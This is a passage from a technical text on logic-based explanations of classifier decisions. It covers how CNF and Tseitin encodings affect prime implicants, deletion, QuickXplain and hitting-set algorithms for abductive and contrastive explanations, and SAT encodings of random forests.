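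### Reading explanations off the clauses

The abductive explanations of an approval are the prime implicants of the lender's rule that hold for the applicant. Computing the prime implicants of the Tseitin clauses and then deleting z and o from the results gives wrong explanations, even with the correct, two-sided clauses.

A term entails a CNF exactly when it makes at least one literal true in every clause, provided no clause contains both a variable and its negation. So we can find the prime implicants that hold for a given applicant by hand. The table lists the literals that are true in each clause for two approved applicants, with o asserted. The circuit computes z = 1 for (1,1,1) and z = 0 for (0,1,1).

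| Clause | True at (1,1,1) | True at (0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ¬z ∨ x1 | x1 | ¬z |
| 2. ¬z ∨ x2 | x2 | ¬z, x2 |
| 3. z ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 | z | ¬x1 |
| 4. o ∨ ¬z | o | o, ¬z |
| 5. o ∨ ¬x3 | o | o |
| 6. ¬o ∨ z ∨ x3 | z, x3 | x3 |
| 7. o | o | o |

At (1,1,1), clauses 1, 2, 3 and 7 each have a single true literal, so every implicant must contain x1, x2, z and o. These four literals also satisfy the remaining clauses, so {x1, x2, z, o} is the only prime implicant. Deleting z and o leaves {1,2} and misses the other explanation, {3}, even though a guarantor alone is enough for approval.

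At (0,1,1), clause 1 requires ¬z, clause 3 requires ¬x1, clause 6 requires x3 and clause 7 requires o. The only prime implicant is therefore {¬x1, x3, ¬z, o}. Removing z and o leaves {1,3}, but the correct explanation is {3}. The result includes the applicant's lack of income as part of the reason for the approval, which makes no sense under this rule.

The clauses themselves are correct. An explanation {3} means that for every applicant with a guarantor, *some* value of z satisfies the clauses. Here that value has to differ between applicants, since z is 1 for (1,1,1) and 0 for (0,1,1). A prime implicant of the clauses either fixes z at one value for all the applicants it covers or leaves it free, in which case the clauses must hold for both values. Similarly, Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that an encoding of a random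 forest with auxiliary variables can be false for an instance that belongs to the class if those variables are set to the wrong values.

*Entailment vs. Verification for Partial-assignment Satisfiability and Enumeration* (Sebastiani, 2025) calls the two conditions entailment and verification. A set of feature values entails the quantified encoding if every completion of the set has a suitable choice of auxiliary values, and verifies it if one choice works for all completions. Most current search procedures check verification because it takes polynomial time, while checking entailment is coNP-complete. A procedure that relies on verification can still list all the solutions correctly, but it may miss the short descriptions of them, which are what an explainer is meant to find.

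The one-sided encoding only partly solves the problem. For the lender at (1,1,1), z no longer has to be true, so {x3, ¬z, o} is a prime implicant and {3} reappears. But {x1, x2, x3, o} is also a prime implicant of the one-sided clauses, and it projects to the redundant {1,2,3}. Sebastiani gives a formula for which both encodings lose the explanation, (A1 ∧ A2) ∨ (A1 ∧ ¬A2). It is equivalent to A1, so fixing A1 = 1 makes it true. But the variable for the left-hand AND must be true when A2 is true, and the variable for the right-hand AND must be true when A2 is false. No single assignment to these two variables works for both values of A2, so A2 ends up in the explanation.

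In a seven-variable example from Masina and colleagues, fixing three values is enough to make the formula true. With the Tseitin clauses, a solver needs at least nine longer assignments to cover the same inputs, and with the one-sided clauses it needs three. If the encoder first pushes all negations down to the variables and then applies the one-sided encoding, the original short assignment is enough. This repair works whenever plugging in the values reduces the formula to "true" by simple evaluation, so it doesn't help with Sebastiani's formula, where plugging in A1 leaves A2 ∨ ¬A2.

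Another idea is to minimise only the number of features and let the auxiliary variables take any values that satisfy the clauses. *Computing Short SAT Implicants via Ising/QUBO Encodings* (2026) does this by penalising only the variables of interest, and asks whether this guarantees a minimal result. It does not with Tseitin clauses, because at (0,1,1) in the lender example, every satisfying choice still needs ¬x1 to satisfy clause 3, even though ¬z and o carry no penalty.

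### Why implicates survive when implicants do not

An implicate of a formula is a clause that the formula entails, and it is prime if removing any literal would break the entailment. *A framework for good SAT translations* (2014) states that the prime implicates of a function are exactly the prime implicates of its encoding that contain no auxiliary variables. The encoding therefore preserves the function's implicates, although it can corrupt its implicants.

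This suggests a correct way to get explanations from Tseitin clauses, which is to assert ¬o so that the clauses describe refusals. Clause 5 then gives ¬x3. Clause 4 gives ¬z, which together with clause 3 gives ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2. The clauses ¬x3 and ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 contain no auxiliary variables and are the two prime implicates of "refused". Their negations, x3 and x1 ∧ x2, are the two explanations of the approval at (1,1,1), including the one lost before.

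An entailment check applies the same principle to one candidate at a time. The formula t ∧ Enc(κ ≠ c) is unsatisfiable exactly when Enc(κ ≠ c) entails ¬t, which is a clause over the features. So the explanations of a class can be obtained from implicates of the encoding of the other classes. The auxiliary variables interfere when implicants are computed instead from the encoding of the class itself, although that approach looks more direct.

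### Removing the auxiliary variables

One way to keep auxiliary variables out of explanations is not to introduce them. *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022) does this so that explanations mention only the classifier's inputs. It turns each classifier into a decision diagram and writes one clause for every path that leads to class 0. The CNF had 64 clauses on average with ten features but 684,847 with 25, and producing the larger one took about 91 hours on average.

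They could have avoided this by using a Tseitin encoding, which would have grown only linearly with the diagrams (8,626 nodes on average at 25 features). Their method looks for a minimal set of feature values to give up so that the remaining values are compatible with the other class. It never gives up the classifier's own clauses, so the auxiliary variables in those clauses could not have entered an explanation.

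When a task does need a formula over the features alone, resolution can eliminate an auxiliary variable z exactly. It combines each clause containing z with each clause containing ¬z, then discards the originals. With o asserted, the lender's clauses become (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3), and the prime implicants of this CNF are correct. But elimination undoes the saving in size. If the lender has n rules of two conditions each, the resulting formula again has at least 2^n clauses.

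Derkinderen (2024), in *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness*, describes a way to reduce computation by compiling the encoding into a d-DNNF circuit before removing the auxiliary variables. In these circuits the inputs of an AND gate never share a variable, so replacing every auxiliary literal, negated or not, with "true" removes the variables correctly. The same replacement would give wrong results in a CNF. For example, all seven of the lender's clauses contain an auxiliary literal, so they would all become true and the lender would approve everyone. Derkinderen also found that the replacement leaves behind parts of the circuit that are always true. Removing these along with the variables made the circuits 77.5% smaller on average. Ji and Darwiche avoid adding auxiliary variables by building class formulas, which contain only features, directly from the trees.

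### Features with more than two values

A SAT solver needs Boolean variables, so a feature with several values also needs an encoding. Choi and colleagues studied which encodings preserve prime implicants. In their setting, an explanation can restrict a feature to a set of values, such as "x1 or x3". They want to translate each Boolean prime implicant back on its own, one feature at a time, but two of the three encodings they tried do not allow this.

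The prefix encoding represents a four-valued feature with three bits and sets the first i − 1 bits to 1 for value xi, so the codes for x1 to x4 are 000, 100, 110 and 111. Suppose a class consists of the inputs with value x1 or x3. A Boolean term that covers both 000 and 110 must leave the first two bits free, so it also covers 100, the code of x2. An algorithm that searches for terms therefore cannot return the explanation "x1 or x3".

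The highest-bit encoding labels the three bits 2, 3 and 4, and the highest label whose bit is 1 determines the value. The code 000 stands for x1, while x3 has two codes, 010 and 110. For the same class, the Boolean formula has two prime implicants. One sets bit 3 to 1 and bit 4 to 0, which covers both codes of x3 but not x1. The other sets bits 2 and 4 to 0, which covers x1 but only one code of x3, so it doesn't correspond to any set of values.

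The third option is one-hot encoding, which gives each value of a feature its own bit and requires exactly one of those bits to be true. Choi and colleagues write Ψ for all these constraints together. They adapt the encoding to prime implicants by changing the usual practice in two ways. First, they express a set of values by ruling out the others. For a feature with three values, "x2" becomes ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3, and "x1 or x2" becomes ¬x3.

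The other change concerns the constraints Ψ. Take two features X and Y with three values each, and a class Δ that contains every input with X = x1 or Y = y1. Its Boolean version Δ_b is (¬x2 ∧ ¬x3) ∨ (¬y2 ∧ ¬y3). X = x1 is enough for the class, so ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3 ought to be an implicant. The usual way to add the constraints, Δ_b ∧ Ψ, gives the right five solutions but the wrong implicants. If y1 and y2 are both true, Ψ makes the whole formula false, even though X = x1 still holds. A term has to fix all six bits to rule out such cases, so every "explanation" is a complete input.

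The correct formula is Ψ → Δ_b, which is true whenever the bits violate the constraints. Impossible combinations of bits therefore no longer rule out an explanation, and ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3 is correctly a prime implicant. The formula also has unwanted prime implicants. For example, x2 ∧ x3 is one only because no input satisfies it, and x1 is redundant because it is equivalent to ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3 under the constraints. Choi and colleagues prove that the prime implicants of Ψ → Δ_b that contain only negated bits and are consistent with Ψ correspond one-to-one to the prime implicants of Δ.

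Solver-based explainers avoid these difficulties. Choi and colleagues mention Xplainer, a system by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, which uses the ordinary one-hot encoding and gets correct results because it uses a SAT solver only to check whether formulas are consistent. To check entailment, the solver searches for a counterexample that satisfies the constraints Ψ by testing t ∧ Ψ ∧ ¬Δ_b. This formula is unsatisfiable exactly when t entails Ψ → Δ_b, so adding the constraints to the counterexample search with AND has the same effect as adding them to the class formula with an implication.

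### A rule for each task

Counting the inputs in a class, or computing the probability of the class on random inputs, requires a stricter encoding than checking entailment does. The full Tseitin encoding preserves the number of solutions, so Derkinderen can give both literals of each auxiliary variable weight one in a weighted count without changing the result. The one-sided encoding and the highest-bit encoding, in which x4 alone has four codes, both overcount.

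An entailment check requires an encoding with at least one solution for every input in the encoded class and none for any other input. Counting requires exactly one solution for every input in the class. Prime implicants must be computed from a formula that contains only the feature variables, and if those are one-hot bits, the one-hot constraints must be added through an implication.

| Encoding | Satisfiability | Counting | Prime implicants |
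|---|---|---|---|
| CNF over Boolean features alone | safe | safe | safe |
| Full Tseitin | safe | safe | only after removing auxiliary variables |
| One-sided | safe with the matching unit clause | overcounts | only after removing auxiliary variables |
| One-hot bits | safe with AND Ψ | safe with AND Ψ | use Ψ → Δ_b and keep negative terms consistent with Ψ |
| Prefix bits | safe if invalid codes are excluded | safe if invalid codes are excluded | unsafe |
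| Highest-bit | safe | overcounts | unsafe |

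## Computing explanations with a solver

An entailment check tests one set of features, and a classifier with m features has 2^m such sets, or 65,536 for the congressman's 16 votes. The simplest method of finding an abductive explanation needs only m checks.

### Dropping features one at a time

The deletion algorithm fixes every feature at its value in the instance, then tries to free them one by one. W is the set of features still fixed.

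```
W ← all features
for each feature i, in some order:
    call the solver on: the features in W \ {i} keep their values,
                        and the model predicts another class
    if the solver finds no such input:
        W ← W \ {i}
return W
```

If the solver finds a counterexample, feature i stays in W. Otherwise i is unnecessary, and the algorithm removes it permanently. Ignatiev and colleagues used this loop to explain neural networks in 2019, but the idea is much older. Marques-Silva traces it to Leslie Valiant's work and mentions that some authors find it implicit in 19th-century work.

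W is a weak abductive explanation throughout. It starts as the full set of features, which is always a weak abductive explanation, and it shrinks only when the solver has confirmed that the smaller set still guarantees the class.

The final W is also minimal. The loop kept each feature i in W because the solver found an input of another class that agrees with the instance on every other feature then in W. The final W is a subset of that earlier W, so the same input agrees with the instance on the final W without i. Removing i therefore breaks the guarantee. Since adding features never breaks a weak explanation (monotonicity), no proper subset of the final W can work either.

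The algorithm makes one solver call per feature, whatever the size of the result. Marques-Silva points out that it can start from any weak explanation instead of the full set of features. Starting from a sufficient set of ten features, for example, takes only ten calls. With a different test, the same loop finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free and fixes a feature whenever the remaining free features can still change the class.

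### The order decides the explanation

Here is the algorithm on the lender's approval of (1,1,1), with two different orders.

| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | {2,3}: no counterexample, drop 1 | {3}: no counterexample, drop 2 | ∅: (0,0,0), keep 3 | {3} |
| 3, 1, 2 | {1,2}: no counterexample, drop 3 | {2}: (0,1,0), keep 1 | {1}: (1,0,0), keep 2 | {1,2} |

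Four of the six orders return {3}, and the two that begin with feature 3 return {1,2}. In general, some order returns each abductive explanation. If the loop tries the features outside a given explanation first, it drops each of them, because the explanation is enough without them. It then keeps the rest, because none is superfluous.

A user who gets a single explanation has thus received one of several correct answers, and the choice may depend only on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet, or it may serve someone's interests. The loop keeps the first feature it tries only if that feature belongs to *every* abductive explanation. Suppose x3 stood for something the lender may not legally consider, such as membership of a favoured group. If the lender always tried x3 first, it could truthfully explain this approval by the applicant's income and clean record and never mention x3. An abductive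 explanation proves only that its own features are enough for the prediction, so the model may still use the others.

Ignatiev and colleagues observed the effect of the order on images of handwritten digits. They trained small neural networks to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3, from 784 pixels. When the algorithm tried removing pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, it dropped the top of the image and kept the bottom. The explanation was logically correct but gave no reasonable hint of why the network predicted that digit. They also tried starting with the pixels far from the centre or with the dark pixels, and suggested that users try such orders until an explanation makes sense to them. None of the orders they show produced an explanation in the exact shape of a 1. A 1 often fits inside a 3, so the explanation also has to fix pixels outside the 1 to rule out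 a 3.

### Conflicts and corrections

Researchers who debug contradictory specifications had long been solving the same problem using different terms. They divide the clauses of an unsatisfiable formula into hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, which they may remove. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a subset-minimal set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard ones. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a subset-minimal set of soft clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable.

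For the lender, the hard clauses are the six gate clauses and ¬o, which together describe a refusal. The soft clauses are the applicant's feature values, x1, x2 and x3. The ten clauses cannot all hold at once, because the lender approved this applicant. The clause x3 contradicts the hard clauses on its own, and so do x1 and x2 together, so the MUSes are {x3} and {x1, x2}. Ending the contradiction requires removing x3 and at least one of x1 and x2, so the MCSes are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

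In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, the abductive explanations from the first section are minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes) and the contrastive explanations are minimal correction subsets (MCSes). The hard part of the formula encodes the condition that the classifier predicts another class, and the soft part contains the instance's feature values. Explainers could therefore use existing algorithms for finding MUSes and MCSes.

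The diagnosis of faulty devices, which Raymond Reiter formalised in logic in 1987, has the same structure. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given what the device did, and a diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would explain the device's behaviour. Marques-Silva turns explanation into diagnosis by treating each feature as a component that "works" if it keeps its value, and a change of class as the observed behaviour. The minimal conflicts are then the abductive explanations, and the minimal diagnoses are the contrastive explanations.

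### Fewer and cheaper calls

Successive checks in the deletion loop differ by a feature or two, so restarting the solver each time would waste most of its work. Modern SAT solvers avoid this by accepting assumptions, which are literals that hold for one call only. The program loads the model's clauses once and passes the fixed feature values as assumptions. Any clause the solver learns follows from the model's clauses alone, so it stays valid for later calls. For example, while testing {1,2} for the lender, the solver may learn ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2, which holds for every refusal, and can reuse it in the next test.

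The loop must add and remove constraints between solver calls, which also limits the choice of solver. For this reason, Ignatiev and colleagues did not test several faster tools for analysing neural networks in their 2019 experiments.

When a solver finds no counterexample, it can also return the assumptions it used in the refutation, which form an unsatisfiable core. The algorithm can then drop every feature outside the core at once. In the first test of the order 1, 2, 3, the assumptions are x2 and x3, and the contradiction comes from x3, clause 5 (o ∨ ¬x3) and ¬o. The core is {x3}, so the algorithm drops feature 2 without testing it. The test of the empty set is also unnecessary because κ is not constant, so the algorithm needs one solver call instead of three. A core may still contain superfluous features, so the algorithm usually has to continue the deletion tests on the features in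 the core. The solver's choice of core is a second arbitrary influence on which explanation the user sees.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, drops features in blocks instead of one at a time. It splits the features into two halves and tests whether the first half is enough to guarantee the prediction. If so, a single solver call removes the whole second half. If not, the algorithm keeps the first half fixed while it finds which features of the second half are needed, then fixes only those while it reduces the first half. It applies the same procedure recursively to each half.

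Suppose a lender asks eight questions but approves exactly those applicants who answer yes to the third. For an applicant who says yes to all eight, the deletion algorithm makes eight calls. QuickXplain makes four:

1. It fixes features 1 to 4. The solver finds no refusal, so 5 to 8 go.
2. It fixes 1 and 2. The solver finds a refusal, so the explanation needs something from 3 and 4.
3. It fixes 1, 2 and 3. The solver finds no refusal, so 4 goes and 3 stays.
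4. It fixes only 3. The solver finds no refusal, so 1 and 2 go.

Rodler (2020) proved in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* that QuickXPlain returns a minimal set for any monotone property. The algorithm needs only yes-or-no answers from the solver, so it also works with tools that cannot report a core. QuickXPlain was widely used before Rodler's proof, but Rodler found only one earlier proof, for a variant that nobody had shown to be equivalent to Junker's version. In Rodler's experience, even university professors had to work through an example before they could follow the recursion.

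Halving is not always faster than deletion. According to *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011), QuickXplain takes up to 2k(log(s/k) + 1) calls to find a set of size k among s elements. With base-2 logarithms, an explanation that fixes ten of 784 pixels takes at most about 146 calls, compared with 784 for deletion. But the digit explanations in the 2019 experiments fixed 63.92% of the pixels on average, or about 501, which raises the bound to about 1,650 calls. The bound is lower than the number of calls deletion makes only when the explanation contains less than an eighth of the features. This may be one reason why, as Marques-Silva reports, most practical explainers use variants of the deletion loop.

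### Each kind of explanation hits the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. It is minimal if none of its proper subsets is a hitting set. By the duality theorem, the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

Ignatiev and colleagues derived this in 2020 from Reiter's results on diagnosis. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) directly proves a version for inputs with missing values. When no values are missing, a short proof needs only monotonicity and the fact, from the first section, that a set Y is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside Y are not a weak abductive explanation.

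- Suppose that X misses some contrastive explanation Y. Then X lies entirely outside Y. The features outside Y don't guarantee the class, so X, which is a subset of them, doesn't either.
- Suppose that X does not guarantee the class. Then the features outside X can change it, so they contain a contrastive explanation, and X misses that explanation.

X is therefore a weak abductive explanation exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation. The subset-minimal weak abductive explanations are then the subset-minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, which proves the first half of the theorem. The second half follows by exchanging the roles. If Y misses an abductive explanation, that explanation stays fixed while Y varies, so the class cannot change. Conversely, if varying Y cannot change the class, fixing the features outside Y guarantees the class, so those features contain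 an abductive explanation that Y misses.

For the approval of (1,1,1), the contrastive explanations are {1,3} and {2,3}. Feature 3 is in both, and a hitting set without it needs both 1 and 2. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {3} and {1,2}, which are the two abductive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits {3} and {1,2} must contain 3 and either 1 or 2, which gives {1,3} and {2,3} again. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), the only abductive explanation is {2,3}, and its minimal hitting sets are {2} and {3}.

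The theorem implies that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, so an auditor looking for a forbidden feature can search whichever kind is easier to list. Marques-Silva reports that deciding whether a feature occurs in any explanation is in general harder than an entailment check, and hard in the same way as finding a smallest explanation. Features that occur in *every* abductive explanation are much easier to find, because they are the contrastive explanations of size one and one solver call per feature finds them all. The approval of (1,1,1) has no such features.

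With more than two classes, the theorem covers only contrastive explanations that allow a change to any other class. Ignatiev and colleagues note that it does not extend to explanations of why the classifier chose one class over another specific class.

### Listing every explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had found a way to enumerate abductive explanations directly, so enumerating them required computing contrastive explanations too. The obvious method is to compute all the contrastive explanations and then their minimal hitting sets, but if there are too many contrastive explanations, it never produces an abductive one. Explainers have adapted MARCO, an algorithm for listing minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes), to find both kinds of explanation together.

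The method uses a second SAT solver as a map of the sets it hasn't covered yet. The map has one variable u_i per feature, which is true if feature i is free and false if it is fixed. It contains no clauses about the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The map solver picks any assignment that satisfies its clauses, which divides the features into a free set and a fixed set. If there is no such assignment, the enumeration is complete.
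2. The model's solver tests whether the fixed features guarantee the class.
3. If they do, the deletion loop shrinks the fixed set to an abductive explanation. If they don't, the loop shrinks the free set to a contrastive explanation.
4. A new clause in the map excludes the result and all its supersets. For an abductive explanation, the clause requires at least one of its features to be free. For a contrastive explanation, it requires at least one to be fixed.

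Here is one possible run for the lender at (1,1,1).

| Round | Free | Fixed | Do the fixed features guarantee approval? | Explanation found | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | {1,2,3} | yes | abductive {3} | u3 |
| 2 | {3} | {1,2} | yes | abductive {1,2} | u1 ∨ u2 |
| 3 | {1,3} | {2} | no, (0,1,0) | contrastive {1,3} | ¬u1 ∨ ¬u3 |
| 4 | {2,3} | {1} | no, (1,0,0) | contrastive {2,3} | ¬u2 ∨ ¬u3 |
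| 5 | none left | | | | |

In round 5, the first clause makes u3 true, so the last two clauses make u1 and u2 false, which violates the second clause. If the map solver had chosen differently, the explanations would have been found in a different order.

No round repeats an explanation, because the map's clauses rule out every fixed set that contains a known abductive explanation and every free set that contains a known contrastive one. The method also finds every explanation. Suppose it stopped without finding an abductive explanation A. A is minimal, so it contains no other abductive explanation, and by duality it includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Fixing exactly the features in A would therefore satisfy every clause in the map, so the method would not have stopped. The same argument works for a missed contrastive explanation. The number of rounds is therefore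 the total number of explanations plus one.

In the version that Ignatiev and colleagues describe, each candidate is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far. If fixing the features in this set guarantees the class, the set needs no shrinking, because every proper subset misses some contrastive explanation. Only failed candidates require further work, and each reveals a new contrastive explanation.

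*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* compares this choice with the reverse, in which the candidates are contrastive. Its classifiers are automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. Each letter is a feature. Aiming for abductive explanations was usually faster, particularly after a first pass had collected all the contrastive explanations of size one. Completed runs averaged 19.36 seconds with that first pass and 21.59 without it, compared with 23.97 when aiming for contrastive explanations. However, aiming for contrastive explanations did better on the hardest cases, so the method with the best average is not always the best choice.

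### When there are too many to list

The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose the lender has n rules of two conditions each, and an applicant meets none of the 2n conditions. To get approved, the applicant has to meet both conditions of one rule, so there are n contrastive explanations, one for each rule. An abductive explanation has to hit all of them, so it fixes one unmet condition from every rule, which gives 2^n abductive explanations. With 20 rules, this refusal has 20 contrastive explanations and 1,048,576 abductive ones. The abductive explanations correspond one-to-one to the clauses that multiplying out produced in the section on the Tseitin transformation. The Tseitin encoding can keep the formula small, but it can't reduce the number of explanations. For an applicant who meets all the conditions, the counts are reversed, with 20 abductive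 explanations and 1,048,576 contrastive ones.

No abductive explanation contains another, which limits how many a decision can have. With 16 features, the maximum is 12,870, the number of ways to choose eight features from 16. The congressman's decision had only 30.

Decisions made by classifiers trained on data often have few enough explanations to list. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees, on six datasets and enumerated all the abductive explanations for every instance. The average number of explanations per decision ranged from 1.8 on data from the Lending Club loan website to 59.2 on German credit data, and the average number of solver calls rose from 15.8 to 748.2. The models were moderate in size, with 50 shallow trees per class, and for the spam dataset the researchers had cut each email down to ten words to make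 the computation manageable.

Long inputs are harder. One group of tests in the automata experiments used rejected words of up to 1,000 letters. The runs that targeted abductive explanations and hit the ten-minute limit had found nearly 52,000 of them on average, but only about 540 contrastive ones. Many places in a long word can be altered to make it match a pattern, and when these places don't overlap, the abductive explanations multiply as they do for the lender with 20 rules.

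An incomplete list can still be informative. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, then listed contrastive explanations in order of size. For a real 6, many had size one, meaning that changing a single pixel near the edge of the image could change the classification. The generated images often had a few grey pixels at the edge, which real ones rarely have, and the model had apparently learned to use this defect. A complete list makes formal feature attribution possible (see the comparison with LIME, Anchors and Shapley values).

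### Finding a smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm can return an explanation far larger than necessary. If a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or meets all of 99 other conditions, an applicant who has a guarantor and meets all 99 conditions has one explanation with a single feature and another with 99. The algorithm returns the longer one if it tries deleting the guarantor first.

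Hitting sets offer a way to find a smallest explanation without listing them all. The 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues keeps a collection of sets that any explanation must hit. In each round it computes a smallest hitting set of the collection and checks whether fixing those features guarantees the class. If so, it returns the set. If not, it takes the counterexample and adds a new set to the collection, made up of the features on which the counterexample differs from the instance. A possible run at (1,1,1) looks like this:

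| Round | Sets to hit | Smallest hitting set | Counterexample | Set added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ∅ | (0,0,0) | {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {1,2,3} | {1} | (1,0,0) | {2,3} |
| 3 | {1,2,3}, {2,3} | {2} | (0,1,0) | {1,3} |
| 4 | {1,2,3}, {2,3}, {1,3} | {3} | none | |

Each added set is a weak contrastive explanation, since changing those features did change the class. By duality, every abductive explanation hits it. The smallest hitting set of the collection is therefore never larger than the smallest abductive explanation, so if it guarantees the class, no abductive explanation is smaller. The loop ends because each candidate hits every set already in the collection but not the set added from its counterexample. Each round therefore adds a new set, and there are only finitely many sets of features.

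Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that MaxSAT and integer programming solvers can find one in practice, and that the hitting-set approach is often more efficient than searching directly for a smallest explanation. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all the hard clauses and as many of the soft ones as possible. The worst case remains exponential because the collection may have to grow very large before its smallest hitting set passes the check.

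A smallest *contrastive* explanation is much easier to find. The program can use a solver to look for an input of another class that differs from the instance in at most k features, and find the lowest possible k by binary search. With 784 pixels, this takes about ten solver calls. MaxSAT finds a smallest contrastive explanation in one call by keeping as many of the instance's feature values as possible.

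The difference comes from the quantifiers. A contrastive explanation of size k exists if *there is* a set of k features and *there is* an input that differs only on those features and has another class. Since both parts assert existence, a solver can search for the set and the input at the same time. An abductive explanation of size k exists if *there is* a set of k features such that *all* inputs that match the instance on them have the predicted class. A solver can guess the set, but it then needs another search to confirm the guess.

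Problems of this "there is … such that all" form make up Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP on its first level. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that deciding whether a neural network's decision has an explanation of at most a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in that class. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) states the same result for discrete and continuous inputs. If a method could always find a smallest explanation with a polynomial number of solver calls, the levels of the hierarchy above NP would collapse into one, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

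The difficulty of computing an explanation depends on the model, sometimes on small details of it. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) studies classifiers that label an input by a vote over the labels of the k most similar training examples. With yes/no features, the problem is NP-complete for k = 1 but Σ₂ᵖ-complete for k = 3.

In the 2019 experiments on small neural networks, the extra computation shortened explanations only slightly. On the nine datasets where both methods finished, minimal explanations contained about 58% of the features on average and smallest ones about 53%. The largest difference in the number of features was on a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, where minimal explanations averaged 11.42 features and took 0.06 seconds each, while smallest ones averaged 9.39 and took 2.89 seconds. On three other datasets, the search for smallest explanations didn't finish within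 the half hour allowed for each dataset, and for the handwritten digits it didn't find one within an hour.

Smallest explanations have since become practical for some other models. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) supports them for random forests and boosted trees. According to the automata paper, its enumeration can also produce a smallest explanation first, if each candidate is a smallest hitting set rather than just a minimal one. A user can then stop after one explanation or ask for more.

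## Encoding tree ensembles

A decision tree tests one feature of an input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which is labeled with a class. One tree is often inaccurate, so practitioners train many and combine them. In a random forest the trees vote, and in a boosted-tree model each tree adds a score to one of the classes. Neither closely resembles the lender's circuit, because the tests compare real numbers with thresholds and the model then counts the votes or adds up the scores.

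Earlier explainers for boosted trees used solvers with built-in arithmetic. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, showed that a random forest can be explained using only clauses and a SAT solver. They also proved that a polynomial-time method for explaining forests is unlikely to exist.

### Thresholds and intervals

Izza and colleagues illustrate the encoding with three trees trained on the Iris dataset, which contains flower measurements from the species Setosa (class 1), Versicolor (class 2) and Virginica (class 3).

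| Tree | First test | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sepal length ≤ 5.55 | Versicolor if sepal width ≤ 2.75, otherwise Setosa | Versicolor if petal width ≤ 1.55, otherwise Virginica |
| 2 | petal width ≤ 0.75 | Setosa | Versicolor if petal length ≤ 4.75, otherwise Virginica |
| 3 | petal width ≤ 0.75 | Setosa | Versicolor if petal width ≤ 1.65, otherwise Virginica |

The flower to explain has a sepal length of 6.0 cm, a sepal width of 3.5, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2. Tree 1 votes for Versicolor and the other two for Setosa, so the forest predicts Setosa.

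A petal width can take infinitely many values, but the forest only compares it with 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65. Widths of 0.2 and 0.7 therefore pass and fail the same tests. Cutting every feature at its thresholds divides the feature space into 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 boxes, and the prediction is constant inside each box. The encoder collects the thresholds from all the trees and creates one variable for each:

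- a: sepal length ≤ 5.55
- b: sepal width ≤ 2.75
- c: petal length ≤ 4.75
- d1, d2, d3: petal width ≤ 0.75, ≤ 1.55 and ≤ 1.65

Petal width has four intervals, and each gets a variable too, defined by I1 ↔ d1, I2 ↔ (¬d1 ∧ d2), I3 ↔ (¬d2 ∧ d3) and I4 ↔ ¬d3. The Tseitin clauses for AND encode these definitions. The flower's petal width of 0.2 becomes the single literal I1, which the deletion loop can assume or drop. Assuming I1 gives the same answer as fixing the width at 0.2, because the forest treats all widths in an interval alike.

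Two more clauses, ¬d1 ∨ d2 and ¬d2 ∨ d3, enforce the order of the thresholds. They are easy to forget because the order seems obvious when the variables are read as inequalities. All three trees classify a flower with measurements 6.0, 3.0, 5.5 and 2.0 as Virginica. The literal I4 represents its petal width and makes d3 false. Without the order clauses, the solver can still make d1 true, and trees 2 and 3 then vote for Setosa. This counterexample is false because its petal width would have to be both at most 0.75 cm and more than 1.65 cm.

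The encoding combines the one-hot and prefix encodings that Choi and colleagues studied. The interval variables are one-hot bits, and the negated threshold variables are prefix bits. Prefix bits are safe here because the order clauses exclude the invalid codes. Categorical features have no order, so each value gets its own variable.

The threshold variables also save space. Each is linked only to its neighbours, so the total length of these constraints grows linearly with the number of thresholds, k. Defining each test instead as an OR of the intervals it covers, such as I1 ∨ I2 ∨ I3 for a petal width of at most 1.65, would make the total length grow with k².

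### One clause per path

The variable y_ij means that tree i votes for class j. For each path from the root of a tree to a leaf, the test results along the path imply the tree's vote, and this implication is a single clause.

| Tree | Path | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b → Versicolor | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ y12 |
| 1 | a, ¬b → Setosa | ¬a ∨ b ∨ y11 |
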